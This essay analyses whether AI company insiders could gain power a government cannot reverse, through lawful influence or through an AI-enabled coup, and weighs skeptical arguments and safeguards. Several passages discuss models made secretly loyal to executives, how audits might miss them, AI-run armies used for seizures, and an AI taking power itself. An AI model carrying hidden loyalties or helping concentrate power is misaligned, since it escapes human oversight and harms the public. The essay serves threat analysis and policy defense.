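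Huq and Ginsburg (2018) find that over the previous quarter-century, the risk of sudden democratic collapse fell while the risk of slow decline rose sharply. Bermeo also finds that coups against democracies have become much rarer since the 1960s. But the people who benefited from the slow declines were mostly presidents, prime ministers and their parties, so we can infer little about company insiders from this evidence alone.

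Showing that insiders had gained power would require cases where the leader gave way to the company on something he cared about. The Guptas' influence over ministerial appointments would count. The survival of SpaceX's contracts is weaker evidence because Trump himself wanted the launches.

### The case for a stronger partner

Someone who expects insiders to dominate can reply that no earlier oligarch supplied anything like advanced AI. Rosneft could pump Yukos's oil without Khodorkovsky, and other builders could do Simicska's work. But if a government used one company's models to run the tax office, advise ministers and analyse intelligence for the police, and no rival's models could replace them, the leader couldn't ruin the company without crippling his own government. The company would also know a great deal about him, and the officials who might have run the state without it would have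 left years earlier.

A ruler's ultimate advantage over a businessman has been command of the police. Khodorkovsky's billions did not protect him when armed agents boarded his plane. This advantage would weaken if the police relied on an AI company's systems to find people and coordinate operations, and it could disappear if those systems were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

The ruler could still fight back. His agents could seize the data centres and copy the models, and he could threaten or bribe the engineers. He might also buy from several companies so that none became indispensable, as the Pentagon tried to do. If AI progressed enough for models to replace the company's engineers, a government with a working copy might no longer need the company, provided it could trust the copy.

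The balance of power between a government and a company could therefore change several times. Russia's businessmen looked stronger than the state in 1996, but by 2003 they were at its mercy. An AI company might have the most leverage after a government has come to rely on its models but before the government can run and improve them itself. A leader who expected this would have reason to take control of the company early, while he still had officials who could manage without it.

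## Is the lawful route more likely than a coup?

AI companies already sell to governments, lobby them and pay for election campaigns, while none is known to have attempted a coup. Insiders are therefore far more likely to take the lawful route. But most companies that gain influence never come close to control, so the lawful route may not be more likely than a coup to leave insiders with power nobody can check.

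### The case in five premises

The case for the lawful route has five premises:

1. Lawful steps carry little personal risk.
2. They need no conspiracy.
3. Ordinary commercial motives produce them without any plan.
4. Corporate influence is common, whereas coups in mature democracies are very rare.
5. No single lawful step triggers resistance.

An executive who plots a coup risks a long prison sentence for as long as the evidence survives. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson imagines a company that trains a secretly loyal model. Five years later, somebody invents a better test, runs it on a stored copy of the model and exposes the plot. He contrasts this with a president, who can centralise power openly while claiming a legitimate reason for each step. A company that stays within the law can also act openly, since it has no crime to hide.

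Staying within the law doesn't always keep powerful businesspeople safe. Jack Ma lost control of Ant after he criticised China's regulators, and Lajos Simicska lost his state contracts after he quarrelled with Orbán. But both men faced governments with few checks on them. In a country with independent courts, a company that becomes too powerful is more likely to face a lawsuit or a breakup. Rockefeller grew richer after Standard Oil was broken up.

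Unlike selling AI products, a coup also needs accomplices who keep quiet. Davidson told AXRP that someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would ideally recruit both the staff who shape a model's goals and the staff who test it for hidden ones. Any of them could inform on the others. AI could remove much of this difficulty, however, by replacing human accomplices with systems that wouldn't talk to journalists. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million very capable people plotting for him.

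The second premise is therefore strong today but will weaken as companies automate their own research. Even then, a plotter would have to avoid detection by the military buying the AI. Davidson expects an automated military to run hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors might notice flaws in the designs. He doesn't know whether one company's AI could secretly keep control of all those systems.

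The third premise has some support from economic theory. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models family lines that compete for resources, where a family with more power is more likely to win the next conflict. If nothing checks the competition, power in a large society "inevitably" ends up with a few families, even if none of them plans to rule. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses "generically" instead, which in mathematics usually means "in all but special cases". The model can't show that AI companies will gain control, because its result assumes that nothing checks the competition, and whether courts and voters would check it is in dispute.

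Another objection to the third premise is practical: if nobody at a company is aiming for control, nobody will push for it when the profitable steps run out. One reply is that a supplier can have control before anyone there wants it, as with the ministry that would rather drop its audits than pay to switch. But somebody would still have to use that control. When 80,000 Hours asked Hadshar whether deliberate power-seeking worried her more than structural forces, she leaned towards yes, and said we will probably get a world where powerful people pursue power strategically. If she is right, control is more likely, but accepting her view means giving up the claim that no plan is needed.

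### The missing cases of lawful control

The fourth premise compares an early stage of the lawful route with the end of a coup. A company that influences a law has taken a step towards control, whereas a group that carries out a successful coup already has control, at least for a while. The proper comparison for coups would be companies that lawfully gained power their governments could not take back.

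Almost no company has gained power over a country lawfully and kept it. The East India Company may be the nearest case, since it governed much of India under a British charter. But it won a large part of that territory by war, so Indians had reason to see its rule as a seizure, and Parliament took its powers away in 1858. American railroads and trusts also lost much of their political power once governments acted effectively against them.

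The record of coups is also a poor guide to AI companies, because soldiers carried out most of them. Davidson told AXRP that companies have rarely staged coups. He gave the example of the "banana republics", poor countries where rich American fruit companies had political power and one arranged a military coup. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize a state. He suggested this was because the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and because several manufacturers would have to collude. AI could remove both obstacles if weapons become autonomous and a single AI supplier becomes dominant.

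### Would anyone resist?

The fifth premise is the only one directly about whether lawful accumulation would succeed. It looks doubtful after the 2026 midterms, when voters turned against data centres and several candidates the industry had supported. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected more broadly that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, and that those who would lose from it include rival AI companies and people who are already very rich. A slow route gives them years to organise.

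Hadshar replies that potential opponents may be focused on other issues. People who fear a war or have just lost their jobs might vote on those issues, and others might care most about whether AI systems deserve rights. Wealthy opponents would have to distinguish ordinary collusion between business elites from a change that would permanently cost them their power. They might also accept a payoff. If AI made everyone who owned capital much richer, many of them could decide that political rights weren't worth fighting for.

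This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Hadshar concedes that she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at its present pace, but she doesn't find it plausible that it will.

Barnett considers the related problem of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He finds no clear point of no return, so officials might realize only afterwards that they had passed one. This supports the fifth premise, since people can't rally against a decisive step that they can't identify. But he also classes AI companies' influence as reversible. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and thinks company influence would worsen its effects. On this view, the danger is that companies' influence will be left unchecked until society has become dependent on AI.

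### Comparing the routes with two numbers

For each route, the chance that it puts insiders in control is *a* × *s*. Here *a* is the chance that insiders at some frontier AI company take the route during, say, the next 20 years, and *s* is the chance that, if they do, they end up with power that the government can't take back.

Every number in this table is invented. The first row assumes that insiders will very probably keep building lawful influence but have only a 1% chance of turning it into control. It also assumes a 2% chance that insiders will try a seizure and a 30% chance that an attempt would work.

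| Invented case | Lawful route | Seizure | More likely route to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% | Lawful |
| Lawful *s* halved | 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.45% | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% | Seizure |
| Seizure's *a* doubled | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 0.04 × 0.3 = 1.2% | Seizure |
| Both values of *s* doubled | 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% | 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% | Lawful |

In the first row, insiders are 45 times as likely to take the lawful route as to attempt a seizure, so the lawful route is the more likely path to control unless a seizure is more than 45 times as likely to succeed. With the values in that row, a seizure is 30 times as likely to succeed. Halving the lawful route's chance of success (*s*) from 1% to 0.5% would make a seizure 60 times as likely to succeed and reverse the ranking, and few people could say with confidence which of those two values is right.

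The premises about personal risk, conspiracy and commercial motives all concern *a*, and they give good reason to think that insiders will choose lawful steps over a coup. But *a* can't go above 1, so even certainty that insiders will take the lawful route would raise its product only from 0.9% to 1%. Anyone arguing that this route is likely to end in control needs evidence about *s*.

The comparison also has to use the same outcome for both routes. If a company helps a president dismantle a democracy and the president keeps the power, that doesn't count as control by insiders. Officers who seize the capital and give it up a year later have, at best, succeeded briefly. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic system because so much of society was dissatisfied. A low *s* for seizure can therefore reflect the difficulty of keeping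 power as well as taking it.

### If governments no longer needed people

Lawful accumulation of power would be much more likely to succeed if AI made ordinary people unnecessary to the state. Governments would then lose their selfish reasons to look after the people who pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of these incentives "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some states that depend on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a government that gets most of its revenue from AI might have as little reason to represent its citizens as those states do. She said oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

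Hadshar considers two explanations for why Norway is still a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth. Its institutions may have been strong enough before the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might also cope with AI. Or its democracy may have survived because oil supplies a smaller share of its revenue. The second explanation is more worrying, since she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

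The order of events somewhat supports the first explanation. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, while Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s. But no established democracy has drawn 90% of its revenue from one industry, so Norway's experience offers only limited reassurance.

Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and their co-authors describe a broader process called gradual disempowerment. As AI takes over production and shapes what people read, humans lose influence over society without anyone having to overthrow a government. Hadshar says this process overlaps heavily with extreme power concentration. Qureshi noted that the outcome can differ, because AI systems could end up with the power instead of humans, and the power might be spread across many of them. Hadshar thinks it matters little whether humans or AI systems end up in power, and says she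 distinguishes the two mainly to keep her subject manageable.

Neither theory predicts that company insiders will gain power. The ruler of an oil state usually controls the oil. Likewise, a government that owned the AI or could seize it might stop depending on citizens without coming to depend on a company. In gradual disempowerment, the insiders could lose power along with everyone else. The lawful *s* would not rise much unless the state stopped needing its people but still needed the company.

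Hadshar's description of the United States after such a change shows what lawful success might look like. Elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best handouts. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People have little reason to object because they are getting richer, and even if they did object, no strike could stop the oligarchs.

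Voters wouldn't necessarily lose their power as soon as they stopped producing anything. Qureshi pointed out that democracies already let retired and unemployed people vote, because many citizens believe that everyone deserves a say. Hadshar agreed that such values matter but doubted that they would hold everywhere, or survive if AI wrote most of what people read. She also accepted that manual work may become more valuable before AI can do it. Workers would then have more bargaining power for a time and could use it to strengthen institutions.

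The same technology would make a seizure more likely to succeed. A military that took power in the United States today would face mass protests and strikes, and its soldiers might refuse to fire on civilians. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that obedient AI soldiers would fire, and that machines could do the strikers' work. AI labour therefore raises *s* for both routes. The ranking doesn't change if both values of *s* rise in the same proportion, as the table's last row shows.

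### If one company suddenly pulled ahead

A sudden lead would usually favour seizure, because lawful methods take time. Contracts run for years and senators serve six-year terms. A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Davidson found it hard to see how even an elected leader with superb AI advice could lawfully get complete power quickly. A company's executives would start further from that power, since they don't hold office.

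Automated AI research could open a lead much faster than that, and Davidson thinks one company might spend a year with the only system that mattered. Its insiders could then have the means to seize power before anyone else had comparable AI to stop them. They would also know the advantage might not last, which could tempt people who would otherwise be content to wait.

Hadshar agrees that some seizures depend on speed, since a company could build a robot army secretly only if its AI improved extremely fast. She expects persuasion and public confusion to matter more if AI improves more slowly, because they would have time to build on each other. She also thinks many of the economic effects would come late.

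Some cases don't fit this pattern. A head of state could fill the army with personally loyal AI even if several companies had equally good models, so that kind of coup needs no lead. One lawful path, in which a company comes to produce most of the world's output, does need rapid growth. Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened. Hadshar worries that militaries will adopt AI slowly for years and then very quickly. An emergency purchase can be lawful, and it could make an army dependent on one supplier within months.

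The lawful *s* may therefore be highest when AI changes society too fast for institutions to follow but slowly enough for companies to become indispensable. If the change is as gradual as it was with earlier technologies, regulators and voters have time to react, as they eventually did with the railroads. If everything happens within a few months, there is little time to win contracts and replace officials.

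### Lawful deployment followed by a seizure

The two routes can also be stages of one process. A chief executive might first think of a coup after the company has spent ten years selling software to the armed forces. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects power grabs will often come at the end of "some long, messy process". She suggested that by then the group seizing power might be a new kind of organisation made up of people and AI, and plans to protect today's US government from a coup could be irrelevant.

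Davidson describes a similar shift by an elected leader who gains power through the political system but can't gain full control lawfully. The leader then pushes the military to automate carelessly, which gives him the ability to carry out a coup.

Most plausible coups by AI company insiders would need a lawful stage first. Unless a company builds its own army, it can turn military systems against the state only if the military already uses its AI. Lawful sales to the military would therefore raise *s* for seizure. If they raised it from 0.3 to 0.5 in the invented example, the chance of control through a seizure would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, slightly more than the lawful route's 0.9%.

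Insiders who already get their way lawfully, like the executives of the fictional Apex AI, have no reason to risk a coup, but insiders who are about to lose their position might have a strong one. In the scenario invented by Davidson and colleagues, the government tries to break up the company, and the chief executive then sends in his drones. The most dangerous period could therefore come when a company has lawfully gained a great deal of power but the government can still take it back.

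Which route looks more likely can depend on how one counts these mixed cases. Someone who classifies them by their last step will count them as coups, while someone who looks for the cause may attribute them to the years of ordinary sales. Either way, a government that avoids depending on one supplier makes lawful control harder and leaves a would-be usurper with fewer means of seizing power.

### What the published estimates are worth

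Davidson has given the most direct published estimate of how likely a coup is. He told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is 10%, "but it's very made up". He thinks it likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their chief executives will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. He gave these last two steps about 40% each as an illustration.

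Multiplying them gives 16%, which he treated as roughly the same as 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. The estimate therefore seems to include coups by presidents, and he didn't say how much of it was for coups by companies. He noted that a company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, whereas a president would have to demand access. But he also noted that the company would have to hide its models' loyalty, and a president might not.

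Hadshar gave no figure in her 80,000 Hours interview. She said that she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, and that she gives more weight to wealth and to people's ability to understand events, though he takes those seriously too. She was unsure about both people who dismiss power grabs as far-fetched and those who are confident that they matter most.

Likelihood was only one reason for Hadshar's choice of emphasis. She first wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to extreme power concentration because she had come to care more about the other dynamics and thought a profile about coups would be more politically divisive. The attention that published work gives to each route is therefore an unreliable guide to how likely its writers think that route is.

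Davidson's figure doesn't compare the two routes, and neither does the 2% to 20% that Kastner's colleagues gave for a dictatorship by a chief executive. Both estimates also come from a very small field. The forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* names only three organisations that do most of the work in it. One of them, Forethought, employs both Davidson and Hadshar. They wrote the coup report together, so their views aren't independent.

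More forecasters wouldn't solve the problem, because there are so few past cases to learn from. As a rule of thumb, if an event has never happened in *n* independent cases, one can be about 95% confident that its chance in each case is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a 1% chance that lawful influence ends in control would therefore take about 300 comparable companies without any of them gaining control, and ruling out 0.5% would take about 600. There have been far fewer than 300 companies as powerful as the railroads, and none of them could replace a government's workers and soldiers with machines.

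Insiders will almost certainly go on gaining influence lawfully, but the evidence about where this will lead is weak. If AI advances quickly but no company gets far ahead, lawful influence seems somewhat more likely than a coup to end in control, since companies would have years to make themselves indispensable and no moment of overwhelming advantage to exploit. If one company suddenly gets far ahead, a coup becomes the more likely way for its insiders to take control.

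## Which skeptical arguments fail against lawful accumulation

People who doubt that AI company insiders could take power usually have a coup in mind. Their arguments tend to assume that the insiders would have to keep a secret, commit a crime or defeat an army. If every step is lawful, those assumptions are false, and each argument fails unless it has other support. An argument that fails this way is no longer a reason to feel safe from lawful control, though its failure doesn't make such control likely.

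### Leaks, prison and personal ruin

A company would struggle to keep a coup plot quiet, because its staff talk to friends and sometimes leave for competitors. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said he was confident that the leading models share the same basic design, since outsiders would have heard about anything radically different. Davidson agreed that telling a company's whole staff about a planned coup would soon backfire.

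The argument that exposure would end an insider's scheme fails when a company gains power lawfully, because much of what it does is already public. It announces its government contracts and files reports on its lobbying. A leaked memo showing that a ministry had become too dependent on the company to leave might embarrass the company, but would probably please its investors.

Leaks still matter when lawful influence depends on hiding who is behind it. The Acutus news site, for example, published nothing more after Johnston exposed it. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or dangers. An employee who revealed a lawful plan to make an agency dependent might lose her job and have no legal remedy.

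The threat of prison also deters plotters, but only if their plan is criminal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways a leading company could entrench itself, perhaps without committing a crime. The company could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where its legal position would be ambiguous but hard to challenge. It could also use temporary influence to shape regulations that make its power last.

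Courts can still block a merger or fine a company that breaks procurement rules. But shareholders usually bear the cost of a fine, so it deters executives much less than the threat of prison does. Harsher penalties for coups might even push an ambitious executive towards the lawful route.

A failed coup would ruin its leader, and a successful one might too. Filan imagined the head of an AI company who has made a model secretly loyal to him and is 95% sure that it has no hidden goals of its own, which leaves a 5% chance that the AI takes power for itself. Someone with a comfortable life has good reason to refuse that bet. Davidson replied that a company already selling the model has accepted much of this risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the model faster than otherwise, so fear of misaligned AI could deter the plotter.

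The argument from ruin fails against lawful accumulation because it assumes that the attempt is one enormous gamble. Lawful accumulation consists of many small gambles, most of which are worthwhile even if they never bring political power. The donors behind Leading the Future, for example, kept their fortunes after losing some expensive races in 2026.

Two parts of the argument still hold. Rulers who face few checks can ruin a businessman who has broken no law, as Jack Ma found. And a company that sells unreliable AI to a government could lose both the contract and its reputation. But Barnett points out that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, so those leaders may underestimate what could go wrong.

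### Would the state notice and step in?

Governments look for hostile acts by their suppliers. Davidson told AXRP that the US military has serious security practices and already worries about Chinese spies inside AI companies, so it might well discover a plot while looking for something else. If it did, it could arrest the people involved.

A coup also gives the state a moment to act. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it already has, because soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A government that quickly shows it is still in charge can defeat them.

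Unlike a coup, lawful accumulation has no single moment that clearly calls for a response. Officials can see each contract, but usually nobody has the job of adding them up and deciding when there are too many. Police can arrest someone for plotting a coup, but a government that wants to restrain a lawful company has to use an existing statute or pass a new one, and defend its decision in court. These requirements protect companies from officials who want to punish them for criticism, but they also slow down officials with better motives.

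The argument therefore fails on detection but holds on state power if two conditions are met. The government must be willing to use its power, which is less certain if it sees the company as a national champion or depends on it for revenue. It must also be able to act without the company's help. The Pentagon met both conditions when it removed Claude.

The second condition could become much harder to meet. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's models were far better than all others, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

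### Would employees refuse?

Employees can stop a project by refusing to work on it. Davidson says that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so even a president would find it hard to recruit them for a coup. It would be harder for a chief executive, who has no authority over soldiers.

For employees to refuse, somebody has to receive an order that looks wrong. An engineer who connects a chatbot to an agency's benefits database and a lawyer who negotiates the contract renewal are both doing ordinary work. They may never see how dependent the agency has become on the company. Employees who own shares in the company also gain when it wins the contract.

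Staff sometimes object to lawful conduct. Google's employees pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018, and OpenAI's employees persuaded Greg Brockman to cancel his second gift to Leading the Future. These protests changed what Google and Brockman did, but Project Maven and Leading the Future both continued.

This check will weaken as AI does more of the work. In a scenario by Davidson and colleagues, a popular president puts AI systems that obey him throughout the executive branch, and the courts allow it. Some officials resign in protest, but this has little effect because the president wanted to replace the staff anyway. The same could happen inside a company that is automating its own research. Qureshi, summarising Hadshar's views, adds that AI could take over the work of journalists and judges, who now help to stop power from becoming too concentrated.

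### Does the rarity of coups help?

80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That is a good reason to expect few coups, at least while armies consist of people, but it is not evidence about how likely a company is to accumulate power lawfully.

A skeptic can instead point out that almost no company has lawfully gained lasting control of a country. This argument still applies because it is about the lawful route itself, though AI could make the past a poor guide.

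### Would rival companies resist?

AI companies have a strong interest in stopping a coup by a competitor, because that competitor could then take everything they own. They may also be able to help prevent one. Davidson suggests that two companies could build models separately and have them check each other for secret loyalties. The military could go further and let one company's AI operate a robot while another company's AI could shut it down.

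Rivals also limit lawful accumulation, because governments can buy from them instead. Planned Obsolescence describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

But a weak law can benefit all the companies, whereas only one can win a coup. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Three companies can find a common interest more easily than thirty. Hadshar, a guest of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Qureshi's suggestion that closely matched companies could still leave intolerable power with a group of their executives.

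A sudden lead for one company would weaken this protection. Governments could try to keep several companies evenly matched, but Planned Obsolescence warns that this is hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety work.

### Safeguards that wait for wrongdoing

The same problem affects safeguards. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to obey the law and securing them against tampering, even by senior executives. These measures could prevent a coup or discourage anyone from considering one. But an audit finds nothing wrong with a model that has no hidden loyalty and works so well that a ministry can't do without it.

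Training AI to obey the law has a similar limit. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, discuss AI agents that could do computer work as well as human experts and might therefore commit crimes just as capably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such agents would refuse illegal acts even when these served the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employer wants. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify this behaviour before giving AI agents official power.

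An AI lobbyist trained this way would refuse to bribe a senator, but it would still write the amendment that weakens an audit rule, draft advertisements against the senator's opponent and prepare the bid for her state's benefits system. If the amendment passed, every law-following system would obey the new rule. The proposal targets AI that breaks the law, so this isn't a failure by its own standard.

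The law also leaves gaps that matter more for AI than for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, a citizen may write to her representative under her own name. A company's AI could lawfully help a million citizens do the same in a week, each with a different argument, and the representative might no longer be able to tell what her voters cared about before the campaign.

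Stricter obedience isn't always better either. Filan noted that the US Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force, so even a basic legal question can be unclear. He added that the United States began by breaking from Britain illegally. Davidson accepted that a government run by law-following AI might lock in too much. He suggested that when the law is unclear, AI could follow its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule in good faith, though Filan thought "good faith" would be hard to define.

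*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. This standard goes beyond legality, so it could in principle cover lawful conduct that a rule about crime would miss.

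Deciding what counts as illegitimate is difficult. Ordinary lobbying presumably doesn't, so Claude could help Anthropic with a hundred separate lobbying tasks, none of which would look wrong on its own. Anthropic also writes the document and can change it. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of it, put safety first in their summary, by which they mean that Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. A model could follow that priority while its maker became steadily harder to regulate. A company's promise to restrain itself through its own product deserves the same caution whether the company is Anthropic or xAI.

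Safeguards work better against lawful accumulation if nobody has to do anything wrong to trigger them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes sunset clauses that automatically end a government's emergency use of AI, and independent boards that can withdraw permission for it. A sunset clause takes effect even if the supplier has behaved well. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several providers, which reduces dependence whether or not anyone is plotting. Qureshi reports that Hadshar would give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to frontier AI, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government able to use it.

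Measures against one kind of power can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Hadshar has a similar worry about safeguards aimed only at power grabs.

A safeguard that sharply reduces only the seizure risk can lower the total risk less than one that moderately reduces both. In the invented figures used earlier to compare the two routes, insiders have a 0.9% chance of gaining control lawfully and a 0.6% chance of seizing it, or 1.5% in total if no case is counted twice. If audits and law-following AI cut the seizure risk tenfold, to 0.06%, but did nothing about the lawful route, the total would fall only to 0.96%. A measure that halved both risks would lower it to 0.75%.

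This result depends on the starting values. If the lawful route's chance of success were 0.05%, the tenfold cut would reduce the total from 0.65% to 0.11%. Safeguards against coups are worth having in either case, but they can't substitute for limits on dependence unless the lawful route is very unlikely to succeed.

### The skeptic's better replies

A skeptic who accepts all this can still argue that if a company needs ten years to make itself indispensable lawfully, everyone else has that long to notice. 80,000 Hours also accepts that AI may never become powerful enough to concentrate power. For instance, there might be a low limit on how persuasive AI can become, or automated research might speed up progress too little for any developer to keep a large lead.

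This is a good reply if governments use the time. But governments may waste much of it, as they did with the railroads, and a company can use the same years to deepen an agency's dependence. The reply's strength therefore depends on whether the government becomes more or less able to leave its suppliers over time.

Skeptics also argue that voters and courts can reverse companies' gains. Hungary's voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, and several candidates with AI industry money lost in 2026. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi pointed out that even totalitarian states such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union have fallen. Hadshar answered that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single world ruler would have no rivals, and several rulers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal among themselves. But Hadshar is skeptical of claims that anything will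 last forever, and thinks even ten years of extreme concentration of power would be bad enough.

Her answer concerns a world where power is already extremely concentrated, so it doesn't show that voters and courts would fail earlier. A better answer is that elections can continue after they have stopped deciding much. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* describes how leaders can use their legal powers to build a shadow system that determines who holds power, while keeping the outward forms of democracy. It is about political leaders, but it suggests that elections alone don't show that voters can reverse a company's gains. The winners must also be able to carry out a policy that the company opposes. American voters and courts can still bring about such policies, so the skeptical reply is strong today.

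The skeptic can also point out that AI companies are divided. They have funded opposing election campaigns and given the government conflicting advice on chip exports. Officials can exploit such disputes, and each company has reason to expose the others' misconduct. These divisions help the public much less where the companies agree, as they may on limiting their liability or avoiding new taxes.

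### Is the worry unfalsifiable?

The most serious complaint is that calling ordinary influence a power grab makes the accusation impossible to disprove. Winning a contract counts as a step towards control, losing one is taken to mean the takeover is at an early stage, and a lack of objections is taken as proof that the company has shaped what people think. Unions, churches and farmers do many of the same things without anyone accusing them of a slow coup. *The Digital Gorilla* even lists companies' lobbying and donations alongside citizens' votes and protests as examples of how different groups check the state.

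The complaint is fair against anyone who treats influence as proof of coming control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly says that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs's definition also helps, because it requires a scenario to contain three separate things, and a critic can show that any one of them is missing. For example, a company that gains power without disempowering most people doesn't meet the definition.

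The worry becomes testable if those who hold it say in advance what would count against it. Over the next few rounds of government contracts, these observations would:

- A government replaces a major AI supplier that fights to stay, and its services keep working.
- Agencies get terms at least as good at their second and third renewals as in their first contract.
- Legislatures pass rules that the leading companies jointly oppose, and regulators enforce them.
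- Officials can still do essential work in regular drills without the supplier's system.
- No company gets more than a few months ahead, even after AI does most AI research.

People who worry about lawful accumulation should count the removal of Claude and the industry's election losses as evidence against the claim that companies control the US government now. The removal would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had not offered to help with the transition.

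She can reasonably reply that her prediction is about more capable AI and deeper dependence, but she should then say how capable and how deep. If AI did most of the work in several ministries for ten years and those governments still won their disputes with suppliers, her prediction would look wrong. A single clear case of a government abandoning a policy it still wants, because its supplier could otherwise cripple an essential service, would be strong evidence for it.

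The table gives a verdict on each argument for the case in which insiders stay within the law throughout.

| Argument | What it assumes | Verdict | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracies leak | A secret that would end the scheme if it came out | Mostly fails | Leaks can expose hidden funding and contract terms |
| Criminal liability deters | A crime | Fails | Civil penalties, mostly for the company |
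| An attempt would ruin its leader | One all-or-nothing gamble | Mostly fails | Rulers with few checks can still ruin a businessman |
| The state would detect and stop it | An attack that officials can recognise | Detection fails, state power survives | The state must stay willing and able to act |
| Staff would refuse | An order that is plainly wrong | Weakens | Staff protests, until AI replaces the staff |
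| Coups in rich democracies almost never happen | A coup | Fails | Lasting corporate control is also very rare |
| Rival companies would resist | One winner at the others' expense | Survives in part | Rivals limit dependence but may lobby together |
| Slow change leaves time to respond | Nothing about a seizure | Survives if governments use the time | Weaker if AI advances very fast |
| Voters and courts can reverse it | Nothing about a seizure | Strong today | Elections must still be able to change policy |
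| Companies are divided | Nothing about a seizure | Survives in part | Little protection where the companies agree |
| The claim is unfalsifiable | Nothing about a seizure | Succeeds against vague versions | Fails if believers name the evidence that would change their minds |
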